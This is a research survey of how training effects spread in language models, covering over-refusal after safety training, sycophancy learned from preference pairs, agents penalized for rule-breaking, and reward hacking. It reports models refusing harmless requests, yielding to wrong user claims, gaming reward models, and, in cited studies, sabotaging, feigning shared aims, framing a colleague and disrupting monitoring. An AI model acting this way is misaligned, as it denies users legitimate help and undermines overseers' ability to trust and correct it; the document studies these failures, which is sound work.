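The matched examples nearly eliminated refusals of math and database questions, but the model still refused more than half of the harmless requests that looked harmful. It also refused fewer of the truly harmful requests. On two other sets of harmful requests, the share not refused rose from 0% to 3% on one and 2.1% on the other. This model's refusal rates for harmless requests all stayed above the untrained model's, although Xue and colleagues write that their method reduced refusals to below that level.

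Training is unusually harsh when it includes 22,000 ordinary instructions and the model still refuses 96% of school math problems. Lu and colleagues, who traced over-refusal to kernel similarity, trained models on 20,000 instructions from the same collection and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. Their models refused between 28% and 66% of the OR-Bench requests. Matched examples could have a smaller advantage in milder training like this.

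Xue and colleagues also varied how close the contrasting examples were. When they replaced the matched examples with the step 2 versions, the refusal rate for ordinary dialogue rose from 21.1% to 54.6%. With the step 3 versions it rose to 60.3%, about the same as with the generic examples. But the share of harmful requests the model didn't refuse fell from 8.0% to 3.5% with the step 2 versions and 4.2% with the step 3 versions.

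Jenkins and Harrison's pigeons likewise distinguished tones more finely after training with a contrasting tone of nearby pitch than after training with silence as the contrast. The jump to 54.6% is surprisingly large, though, for harmless requests that had lost at most one detail. Xue and colleagues give only one figure for each condition, so some of the jump may be due to chance.

A second experiment supports the value of close contrast. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, such as propaganda. When the training data included no harmless examples, refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 2% to 74%, although XSTest isn't about politics. Refusal also spread usefully, reducing unsafe answers on three general tests of harmful requests from 26.3% to 0.1%.

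In a separate comparison, they added about 5,000 harmless political requests to the training data. Each matched a harmful request in topic but differed in intent. For these harmless requests, training kept the model's probabilities close to their original values instead of teaching it particular answers. On new pairs of this kind, the refusal rate fell from 32.9% to 4.2% for harmless requests and from 91.9% to 87.7% for harmful ones.

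When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced another model's helpful answers with Qwen3-8B's own, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. Comparisons between sets of harmless examples can therefore mislead if the answers also come from different sources.

The effects of training can also spread too little. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to give psychologically informed refusals. The model learned to refuse the kinds of request in its training data but became less likely to refuse other harmful requests. After fine-tuning, it refused only 3.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts, fewer than before, but its refusal rate on the harmful prompts paired with them fell from 59% to 17%.

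### Refusals that rise together

Lu and colleagues followed how the spread develops during training, which final refusal rates don't show. They found that refusals of harmful prompts and of harmless prompts that look harmful rose together.

In one small model, the researchers also tracked the probability of refusing three prompts. The first asked what happens when a hurricane forms, the second how to eliminate jobs at a company, and the third how to "terminate" people the user dislikes. The probabilities of refusing the second and third rose and fell together. Even the probability of refusing the hurricane question reached about 10% early and midway through training. A count of actual refusals would probably not have shown this, since a model can become more likely to refuse and still usually answer.

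Lu and colleagues estimated kernel similarity between 25 prompts of each type. They used only the first token of the answer, which largely determines whether the model refuses, and divided each value by a prompt's similarity to itself. Similarity between harmful and harmful-looking prompts was high throughout, which explains why refusals of both rose together.

Harmful-looking prompts had a higher average kernel similarity to ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts had to each other, so kernel similarity didn't simply track likeness in content. Lu and colleagues suspect this comes from a flaw left over from the model's first stage of training, but they don't know what the flaw's consequences are.

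They then tried to lower the similarity before teaching the model to refuse. In a contrastive stage that took less than a minute, they trained the model on 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that looked harmful. This stage only pushed the two groups' hidden states apart at a middle layer, without teaching the model any answers. The usual refusal training followed.

The contrastive stage raised the share of OR-Bench requests that Qwen2.5-7B answered from 34% to 71%, while its share of safe responses to harmful prompts hardly changed, going from 95% to 94%. Adding the 250 harmful-looking prompts to the refusal training instead raised the share of OR-Bench requests answered only to 53%, and it had no effect on that share for Llama 3. The contrastive stage also lowered Llama 3's scores on two tests of science knowledge, from 56% to 51% on one and from 45% to 39% on the other.

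This is fairly good evidence for the kernel explanation, because Lu and colleagues first made the hidden states less similar, and the refusals then spread less. It isn't conclusive, since making hidden states less similar also changes much else in the model.

A retest by Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) was less encouraging. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* compared the contrastive method with ordinary fine-tuning in three other models, using training data that included 100 harmful-looking requests with helpful answers. The contrastive method reduced refusals of harmless requests more than ordinary fine-tuning did in only 7 of 15 comparisons. With ordinary fine-tuning alone, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 went from answering 26% of OR-Bench requests to answering 66%. Chen and colleagues had less reason to get the most out of the contrastive method because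 they were testing a competing method of their own, which did best or tied for best in 13 of the 15 comparisons.

### Why refusing spreads more easily than helping

Chen and colleagues also asked why models over-refuse even when their training includes helpful answers to harmful-looking requests. Suppose that training on harmful requests moves the weights in direction g. For a harmful-looking request, let r be the direction that makes a refusal more probable and h the direction that makes the helpful answer more probable. A small step of size η then changes the log-probability of refusing, minus that of helping, by about

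η × (r·g − h·g)

If g = (3, 0), r = (2, 1) and h = (1, 2), then r·g is 6 and h·g is 3. Both replies become more probable, but the refusal gains more. In Llama 2, Chen and colleagues found that g was more similar to r than to h, so refusals should become more probable relative to helpful answers if the vectors r and h have similar lengths.

They also found that the gradients for different harmful requests were similar and lay mostly in a few shared directions, so their effects could add up during training. The gradients for helpful answers varied more. One likely reason is that refusals are repetitive. A refusal to help with forgery can use almost the same words as a refusal to write an insult, whereas a recipe and a math solution have little in common.

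Their remedy removes the part of each harmful-looking request's update that lies in the ten main directions for harmful requests. Combining this with a contrastive method similar to Lu and colleagues' worked better than either method alone. They don't claim that these shared directions are the only cause of over-refusal.

Refusals may have more in common than their wording. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied 11 sets of requests that models decline for different reasons, such as danger, missing information or an ability the model lacks. For each set, they averaged the model's internal activity over the requests in it and subtracted the average for harmless requests. This gave 11 directions, many quite different from one another.

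Joad and colleagues then added one direction at a time to the model's internal activity as it answered. With nearly all of them, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, although the wording of the refusals differed. The direction for missing information, for example, produced short expressions of confusion. In Gemma 2, 10 of the 11 directions made the model refuse at least 96% of the harmful requests and 93% of the harmless ones. Rates so close to 100% would hide differences between the directions, but the two rates also rose together when the directions were added at lower strengths.

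Joad and colleagues broke the model's activity down into simpler features and found that a small set of them was active in many kinds of refusal. If training on one kind of harmful request strengthens these common features, it could make the model refuse for other reasons too. This may be what happened when training on political manipulation led Qwen3-8B to refuse harmless questions about other topics. But Joad and colleagues didn't train the model, so their experiment doesn't show that training has this effect.

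### Imitated refusals and penalized answers

Most of these models learned by copying refusals, so the results may exaggerate how far penalties spread. If refusals spread partly because they use similar words, penalties on harmful answers should affect other requests less, because harmful answers vary much more. A penalty also makes a harmful answer less likely without ensuring that a refusal becomes more likely.

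Xue and colleagues also trained the modified Llama 3 by reinforcement learning, which can penalize harmful answers, using a rule that scored each answer by whether it was harmful. When training included generic harmless examples, the model refused 98.5% of the harmful-looking OR-Bench requests, almost as many as after imitation. But it refused only 6.7% of ordinary dialogue and no math problems, compared with 57.2% and 95.8% after imitation. After reinforcement learning, refusals therefore spread mainly to harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

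However, the two kinds of training weren't equally strong. After reinforcement learning, the model failed to refuse 8.2% of the SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 1.4% after imitation. Reinforcement learning also included a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its original behavior. Either difference could explain some of the narrower spread.

Matched examples helped here too, reducing refusals of the OR-Bench requests to 57.1%. But the drawback was larger, as the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the model didn't refuse rose to 25.3%.

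Reinforcement learning can also cause over-refusal, because a model rewarded only for safety can earn a high score by refusing everything. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, therefore mix in harmless prompts and reward helpful answers to them. They note that earlier methods, which used reinforcement learning to make models reason about a request's intent before answering, only partly reduced over-refusal.

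Results with DPO, which penalizes the rejected answer directly, are mixed. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that adding DPO after imitation training reduced a Hausa-language model's false refusals to 11%, while the model still refused every harmful test request. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO on a small Portuguese-language model, none of which stopped it from complying with harmful requests. In one, the training measures were nearly perfect, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

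The wording of the chosen refusals may explain part of the disagreement. According to *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), DPO made the model refuse too often when people wrote the refusals, but not when the model wrote them. The model gave the human-written refusals low probability, so learning them may have required larger changes to the weights.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, found an equally large difference among models trained with DPO to ignore malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. They gave the models 97 harmless multi-step tasks, such as banking and travel bookings. Two of the models refused 46% and 47% of the tasks at the first step, before reading any outside material, while the versions without this training refused 0% and 1%. A third model, which Meta had trained with DPO for the same purpose, refused none.

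## Training experiments with preference pairs and reward penalties

In most of the refusal experiments, models learned by imitating examples. Training with preference pairs or reward penalties also makes some answers less likely, and its effects can be much harder to trace to the training data.

### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tracks sycophancy through the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released its training data and several intermediate versions. The study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model tested could answer correctly. After each correct answer, the user objected without naming a different answer, using one of 11 phrasings such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The sycophancy rate is the share of correct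 answers that the model then changed to wrong ones.

The rate was 12% before DPO and 32% after it, and it hardly changed in the reinforcement learning that followed.

The preference pairs contained no obvious source of the sycophancy, and on the surface they discouraged it. Only 4% of the conversations had more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact. A language model judge found that 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones endorsed the user's views. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, that response was the chosen one just 10.6% of the time.

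The cause was the choice of models that wrote the responses. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model's answer would be better. In the sycophancy test, Qwen3-32B gives in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B gives in 0.6% of the time. Training on these pairs alone made OLMo more sycophantic than training on the full dataset. Most of the other pairs contained responses from a pool of 23 models, which GPT-4.1 judged. Training on those pairs alone produced less than half of the increase.

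Blank and colleagues then swapped the labels on the Qwen pairs, making the small model's responses the chosen ones. The sycophancy rate was 35% with the original labels (38% in the paper's detailed results) and 0.6% with the reversed labels. The model trained on reversed labels also did worse on the full set of test questions, scoring 39% compared with 58%, partly because the test cut off its long answers before they named an option. It still initially answered all 1,000 questions in the sycophancy test correctly, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain its low sycophancy rate.

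In another comparison, the model was trained only to imitate the chosen responses. Its sycophancy rate rose to 21%, an increase less than half as large as with DPO, even though the learning rate was five times as high. Most of the effect therefore depended on the contrast with the rejected responses. Six other methods that use this contrast raised the rate to between 32% and 45%.

DPO on the Qwen pairs also made OLMo far more sycophantic than Qwen3-32B, the model whose responses it was learning to prefer. This resembles the peak shift in Hanson's pigeons, which pecked most at a color beyond the rewarded one. The resemblance is loose, because imitation alone also made OLMo more sycophantic than Qwen3-32B.

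### What the student takes from its teachers

DPO trains a model to make the chosen responses more probable relative to the rejected ones. If one teacher model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, DPO pushes the student model toward any trait that distinguishes the first teacher from the second, including traits that no reader would notice in a single pair. Blank and colleagues therefore expected a student's sycophancy to depend on the ratio of its two teachers' sycophancy rates. They trained 15 students with different pairs of teachers, and the logarithm of this ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy rates.

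Individual pairs of teachers show that the ratio isn't the full explanation. The table gives sycophancy rates in percent for students that all started at 12.5%.

| Chosen teacher | Its rate | Rejected teacher | Its rate | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 13.6 | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | Qwen3-32B | 13.6 | 0.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 46.4 | OLMo-2-32B | 27.1 | 17.9 |
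| OLMo-2-32B | 27.1 | OLMo-2-7B | 46.4 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.3 | Qwen3-4B | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.7 | Qwen3-14B | 5.3 | 6.6 |

The results with the OLMo-2 teachers support the explanation. The smaller teacher is more sycophantic, and the student became more sycophantic when that teacher wrote the chosen responses. With Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B, the student's rate moved in the opposite direction to what the ratio predicts. Some other difference between large and small models, perhaps the quality of their answers, must also affect how a student reacts to objections.

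The test may also measure something other than deference. Qwen3-0.6B almost never changes its answer when a user only objects, but when the user names a wrong option, it accepts that option 59% of the time. Qwen3-32B does so 54% of the time, so the smaller model is slightly more sycophantic by this measure. Before DPO, OLMo already accepted the wrong option a user named about 97% of the time, so its rate had almost no room to rise. DPO may instead have made OLMo more likely to revise any answer that a user questions.

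Developers can avoid the problem by using preference pairs from many teacher models. Tülu 3 was trained on such pairs, and its sycophancy rate fell slightly during DPO, from 11% to 7%. When Blank and colleagues replaced the responses in those pairs with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27%. They tested only student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and only on multiple-choice questions.

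### Could similarity have predicted it?

A generalization gradient based on visible similarity can't predict the effect of reversing the labels. Both versions of the training used the same prompts and responses, so they were equally similar to the test in visible content, but one raised sycophancy and the other nearly eliminated it. A useful measure has to account for which response was chosen and which was rejected.

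It also has to detect very small effects. Suppose that each of 125,000 pairs multiplies the odds of giving in by 1.00001. No test on a single pair could detect this, but together the pairs multiply the odds by about 3.5, which raises a rate of 12.5% to 33%. Reversing the labels divides the odds by 3.5 and lowers the rate to 4%.

To find the responsible pairs, Blank and colleagues calculated how the model's internal activity on the test questions had changed during DPO, and compared this change with the difference in activity between the chosen and rejected response in each pair. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 pairs that matched best had eliminated 63% of another unwanted behavior. This time, removing as many as 60,000 hardly reduced sycophancy.

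They also scored each pair by how much an instruction beginning "You yield to social pressure" raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. A model trained on the 25,000 highest-scoring Qwen pairs was at most 3 points more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs. With OLMo's usual training settings, there was no difference. The method did find influential pairs in a dataset whose responses didn't come from two fixed teachers.

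Despite these failures, internal similarity added up over the whole dataset might still predict the total rise in sycophancy. A random 75,000 of the Qwen pairs were enough to raise sycophancy to 31%, about as much as the full DPO dataset did. If every pair contributes a little, removing the best-matching ones leaves many others that have the same effect. The tests therefore show only that no small group of pairs was responsible.

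Ren and Sutherland's formula should in principle predict how each update affects every other prompt, at least for small updates, from kernel similarity and the direction of the update. But a developer would have to add up a very large number of tiny effects, and a small systematic error in the estimates could be larger than the effects themselves. Asking the two teachers the test questions before training takes much less computation and has worked fairly well, though it requires knowing in advance which behavior to test for.

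### When the user is right

Blank and colleagues counted only changes from a right answer to a wrong one. A model can get a perfect score on such a test by never changing its answer. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) checked whether training against sycophancy makes models ignore users in this way. They took 1,000 questions that models had answered incorrectly, added a hesitant but correct suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is Paris, I am not sure," and counted how often the model accepted it.

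| Method | Llama 2 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to reason step by step, no training | 75.2% | 60.9% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning against sycophancy | 35.2% | 27.4% | 46.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on correct answers | 47.8% | 35.9% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.6% |

Models fine-tuned to disagree with mistaken users rejected more than half of the correct suggestions. The comparison doesn't include an untrained model without the prompt to reason step by step, and that prompt may itself make models more willing to accept suggestions. In the main experiment, it often made sycophancy worse. The size of the drop in acceptance is therefore uncertain, but a model that accepts only 27% of correct suggestions seems unlikely to be using them well.

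The fine-tuning's effect spread to users who were right, where it did harm, and it brought little benefit elsewhere. Llama 2 answered 49% of questions correctly when the user made no misleading claim and 7% when the user did. Fine-tuning raised the 7% to 20%. The effect didn't spread to a closely related kind of sycophancy, in which the model gives a correct answer and abandons it when challenged. On that test, the fine-tuned model scored 8%, compared with 12% for a model without the training.

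Beigi and colleagues' method, SMART, scores the model's reasoning as well as its answer. A search procedure first collects many lines of reasoning for each question. Each step earns a reward based on how much it reduces the model's uncertainty about the correct answer, and steps that increase it can lose points. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on these scores. The resulting models resisted false claims much better than the fine-tuned ones and still accepted most correct suggestions. When trained on only one kind of sycophancy, Llama 2 also improved on the other, scoring 32% on the test compared with 8% for the fine-tuned model.

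The animal experiments suggest a simpler remedy, including many examples in which the user is right. Honig's pigeons needed a condition without shocks before lines on the key controlled their pecking, and a model may need examples of valid corrections before it learns to distinguish them from mistaken ones.

### An agent that stops acting

In reinforcement learning, a developer can penalize a particular action. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, applied such penalties to AI agents, models that carry out a task through a series of actions. Li works at Pine AI, whose agents make phone calls for customers. Such an agent might settle a billing dispute by calling outside business hours or skipping a bank's identity check. A reward for settling the dispute does not discourage these actions and may encourage them.

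One method keeps the reward for finishing the task and adds a program that checks every action against fixed rules. If an action breaks a rule, the penalty applies only to that action's tokens, not to the whole episode.

In simulated customer service and computer administration, agents rewarded only for results solved the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. With the full method, almost no episodes contained a violation, and the agents still solved most tasks. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks where agents type real commands, harmful actions fell from 3.7 per episode to 0.7. The agents also took about three times as many productive actions, so they hadn't just become passive. However, they solved only about one task in ten with either kind of training, and Li and Shi didn't test whether the result holds for agents that usually succeed.

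By contrast, Li and Shi trained a model to prove theorems using only penalties, with one for each faulty step and no reward for a finished proof. Its success rate fell to almost zero in all three runs.

In a simplified example, a model makes four attempts at a proof and loses one point for each error. The first three attempts contain three, two and one errors, and in the fourth the model gives up immediately. The scores are −3, −2, −1 and 0, with an average of −1.5. Giving up scores 1.5 points above the average, the most of the four, so the update makes it more likely.

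If a finished proof earns 5 points and the second attempt succeeds despite its two errors, that attempt scores 3, the average becomes −0.25, and the second attempt gets the largest boost. But if none of the attempts succeeds, the reward changes nothing and giving up again gets the largest boost. With a reward of only 1 point, giving up would score higher than even the successful attempt. Early in training on hard tasks, an agent may fail every time, so the penalty can be the only source of differences between the attempts' scores.

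Li and Shi draw four design rules from their experiments:

1. Penalize specific harmful actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress.
2. Keep a reward for finishing the task, and never train on the penalty alone.
3. Reward the acceptable alternative as well as penalizing the harmful action.
4. Make sure the agent sometimes tries the alternative, if necessary by showing it a few examples, and choose rules that it can't satisfy by a trick.

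The third rule matches the finding that punishment works more reliably when an animal can earn a reward with another response. Following the rule doesn't guarantee success. When Li and Shi added a reward for progress to the penalty for faulty proof steps, the model learned to prove theorems in one of three runs and collapsed in the other two.

Rules can also be harmful if they have little to do with the task. In simulated airline customer service, Li and Shi used general rules such as confirming before taking an action. The agents soon learned to avoid risky actions altogether. Rules derived from the airline's policies, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, prevented this. But they still worked no better than training with the reward alone, because the hard part was working out what the customer wanted.

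Li and Shi also tried replacing the fixed rules with the model's own judgment of its actions. It detected every violation, and only about 6% of the actions it flagged were not violations. But training with it left 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 for the fixed rules, and the agents completed no tasks. Li and Shi attribute the failure to the false alarms. This is weak evidence about how accurate a penalty has to be, because each method had only three runs and the fixed rules succeeded in only one of them.

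### Penalties written during training

Because many qualities of a good answer are too vague for a program to check, developers rely on a reward model, which may also give high scores to meaningless habits. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained one model to write replies to counseling patients and another to write short stories. In both cases, the reward model's scores kept rising while writing quality, measured by a separate test, first improved and then declined.

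The models had picked up habits that the reward model scored highly. By the end of training, about 60% of the counseling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

Baldo and colleagues tried to stop such habits as they appeared. Every five training steps, a second language model read 32 recent answers with their scores, looked for suspicious patterns among the ones the reward model preferred, and wrote a description of at most one new pattern to penalize. A third model checked every answer for the patterns on the current list. The training reward was then

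reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of listed patterns in the answer

A pattern came off the list when it no longer appeared in the sampled answers.

With these penalties, the quality of the counseling replies peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, compared with 3.69 and 3.37 without them. The stories also improved. The replies averaged fewer than two of the listed patterns, down from more than four.

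The penalties had fairly narrow effects. Replies starting with "Okay" kept becoming more common at the same rate until a penalty explicitly covered them, so any earlier penalties had done little to restrain this habit. Their effects may still have spread slightly, because the reward model was reinforcing the habit throughout and could have hidden a small decrease. According to Baldo and colleagues, penalizing a habit in final answers can also suppress it in the model's reasoning, even though the reward model doesn't score that reasoning.

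Rarer habits disappeared within a few steps of being penalized. The most common ones continued at low rates until the end of training, so their penalties stayed on the list. Perhaps the reward model favored the common habits more strongly. Penalizing a habit only once it is universal would not work, because deducting the same 0.5 points from all 16 answers to a prompt has no effect on the update.

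Correcting the reward model itself didn't solve the problem. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to its training data, each contrasting a good reply with one that contained a penalized pattern, and used the corrected reward model to train a new counseling model. The new counseling model raised its score mostly in different ways, and quality declined as before. Removing the known patterns had left room for others, much as gerbils punished for shredding paper began biting the bars.

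### General and narrow suppression

In animals, how widely punishment suppresses behavior depends partly on whether the animal can control the shocks, as Hunt and Brady found with rats.

The theorem-proving experiment doesn't fit this pattern. Every penalty followed a specific faulty step, but the model stopped doing the task altogether. Fear is a poor explanation, because an agent that earns nothing by acting already does better by giving up, the only option that never brings a penalty. The closest animal parallel may be Dunham's rule that the activity most often followed by no shock should increase.

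Azrin's pigeons could still earn food by pecking under either color, and the punishment suppressed pecking mainly under orange. The agents in Li and Shi's full method could likewise finish the task without breaking a rule. But an available reward isn't always enough to keep a behavior going. The dogs that received shocks for eating had food within reach and stopped eating anyway. Similarly, in the example with the four proofs, a 1-point reward fails because the penalties outweigh it.

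### Good behavior in chat, misbehavior in agentic tasks

A penalty can also fail to generalize to situations where it is needed. Anthropic reported such a case in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Its models learned reward hacking on programming tasks, getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problems. They then misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage and pretending to share their developers' aims.

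Anthropic next gave these models ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. According to *Conditional misalignment*, misbehavior fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misbehavior remained on some agentic tests, in which the model carries out tasks with tools.

Punished behavior in animals can also return when the animal moves to a different place. Another possible explanation is kernel similarity, since a chat and a programming task may rely on different weights. Under either explanation, the remedy would be to include agentic tasks in the safety training. Anthropic found that more diverse safety training worked, and so did inoculation prompting.

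*Conditional misalignment* also reports experiments on the same problem with simpler training, in which models only imitated examples. In one, GPT-4o became misaligned after training on insecure code. After further training on 10,000 helpful and harmless chat responses, it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When instructed to format its answer as Python code, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often.

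That remaining effect is small, but mixing the two kinds of data from the start left a much larger effect. When trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22% of the same questions when the formatting instruction was added.

In another experiment, such behavior closely followed the topic of the training examples. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. The safe recipes had confined the bad behavior to fish and the sea, as contrasting stimuli confine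 an animal's responding. The narrower spread made the fault harder to find, because a tester would have to think of asking about fish or the sea.

### Later replications

Outside researchers have had mixed success reproducing the first part of Anthropic's result, that reward hacking leads to broader misbehavior. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried it at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. They told some models about three ways to cheat on programming tests and asked the models not to use them. Other models learned about the same tricks from roughly 70,000 invented articles and blog posts.

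All four models learned to cheat when the prompt described the tricks. When they had only read the articles, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models didn't. Broader misbehavior was inconsistent and came mostly from two tests, one that let the model frame a colleague and one that let it disrupt monitoring. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed the colleague in 65% of cases but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of a standard set of questions. Its average over all the tests was 12.8%.

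Some of this misbehavior may have other causes. The articles made two of the models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found in its own models. One comparison model that had no opportunity to cheat also became slightly worse. But Golechha and colleagues used a stricter judge that counted only clear signs of bad intent, which may make their rates lower than Anthropic's. They report no test of chat-like safety training, the step after which misbehavior remained in agentic tasks.

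Other experiments support the finding that reinforcement learning on a narrow fault can have broad effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that rewarding wrong answers in narrow subjects made reasoning models misaligned on other topics. The effect was smaller in models that had already had safety training, so earlier penalties may offer some protection. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a later reproduction in open models, where even rewards that seemed harmless produced the effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) examines imitation training and confirms the effect in GPT-4o, but reports that it was "far from universal" in 12 open models.

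Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared general and narrow misalignment in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* to explain why training a model on a narrow fault can make it generally malicious. General misalignment fitted the training data better, and small disturbances to the model affected it less. A model could learn the narrow version only when training also penalized it for moving away from its original outputs. López-Ávila and colleagues used a similar constraint to keep refusals of propaganda from spreading to harmless political requests.

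## Comparisons of released models and training checkpoints

The controlled experiments on refusals and preference pairs mostly used small open models, because researchers can train those repeatedly and change one thing at a time. Comparisons of released models cover the systems people use, and they give good evidence of which behaviors rise and fall together. They give much weaker evidence of why, because these systems differ in many ways at once.

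### Suggestions from users and from experts

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) used multiple-choice questions to compare how readily models follow users versus more reliable sources. They added a suggested answer to each question and attributed it either to the user or to a trustworthy source, such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. In half of the cases, the model's first answer was right and the suggestion was wrong, and in the other half the reverse was true.

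Of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and 27% of those from trustworthy sources (experts), while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks far better on users' suggestions alone, but it also rejected most of the experts' suggestions, even though half of all expert suggestions were correct. Sonnet 5 has the opposite fault, since it accepted so many expert suggestions that it must have accepted nearly all the wrong ones.

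The researchers then tried to make each model less sycophantic by giving it instructions and, in two open models, by changing its internal activity. The instructions mentioned only the user, yet the models also became less willing to follow experts. The two declines were correlated at 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones.

In another test, Shapira and colleagues told sycophantic models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. The models adopted users' wrong answers about equally often in both cases, although they could use the same information about the audience when it affected their score on a separate task. This result is more consistent with the view that training reshapes a model's responses than with the view that the model is trying to please someone.

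### Weights that serve both behaviors

To find out whether the two behaviors share weights, the researchers looked for the weights that supported sycophancy in two open models. Setting a weight w to zero changes the model's loss on an answer by about −w times the slope of the loss with respect to w. If a weight is 0.5 and the slope is −0.2, setting it to zero should raise the loss by 0.1 and so make the answer less likely. They ranked the weights by this estimate on 512 sycophantic answers, excluded those most important for ordinary answers, and set the top 1,000 (about one weight in ten million) to zero.

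On new questions, Llama gave in to the user 38% of the time, down from 57%. Removing random weights of similar size had no effect, and general abilities hardly changed in either case. The experts' influence also fell, although the 512 examples contained no experts. The table shows how much a suggestion raised the log-odds of the suggested answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the combined probability of all other options.

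| Suggestion | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| User, right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source, wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Reliable source, right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

A rise of 6.14 in log-odds takes an answer from a probability of 1% to 82%, while a rise of 2.86 takes it only to 15%. In Llama, removing the weights reduced the influence of reliable sources' correct suggestions by 53% and that of users' wrong suggestions by only 35%. The result was better in Qwen, where the influence of the correct suggestions fell by 25% and that of the wrong ones by 42%.

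When Shapira and colleagues repeated the search using suggestions from reliable sources instead of users, about a third of the 1,000 weights matched those from the original search. Repeating the original search with different examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so responses to the two kinds of suggestion share only part of their mechanism. The intervention had no consistent effect on excessive praise or uncritical support for a user's moral views, which people also call sycophancy.

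These results support the concern that penalizing one behavior may also suppress a useful one that depends on the same weights. The formula for kernel similarity implies the same risk. But setting weights to zero is cruder than training, which can use contrasting examples to separate two behaviors. The loss isn't inevitable, since the SMART method made models more resistant to false claims while they still accepted most correct suggestions.

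The comparison of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 doesn't show that a penalty caused the difference between them. Neither model was made by adding one training stage to the other, and Anthropic doesn't publish its training data.

### How firmly a model holds its answer

A model may resist a suggestion because it gives the suggestion little weight or because it was already sure of its answer. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 70% and a wrong one 20%, while a second model gives them 98% and 1%. A user suggests the wrong answer, which multiplies its probability relative to the right answer by eight in both models. The wrong answer now leads by more than two to one in the first model, while the right answer still leads by about twelve to one in the second. The second model seems less sycophantic, although the suggestion influenced both equally. The second model would also be slower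 to accept a valid correction.

Opus 5 may simply hold its answers more firmly than Sonnet 5. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but point out that it can't explain the correlated declines, because there they compared each model with itself.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated a suggestion's influence on a model from the model's firmness in its answer by reading answer probabilities directly. They studied 13 versions of models from five families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ranging from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to released assistants. Training after the base stage multiplied the preferred answer's log-odds lead over the runner-up by between two and twenty, while accuracy on most of the tests changed by only a few points. Because of this larger lead, the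 assistants changed fewer answers when a question came with a wrong suggestion, even though they gave the suggestion no less weight.

Every base model was already influenced by suggestions, and more by a professor's than by an unreliable stranger's. Across ten comparisons of this kind, the result went the same way in the base model and its released descendant in 196 of 200 cases. Merely mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement, so part of this influence isn't deference.

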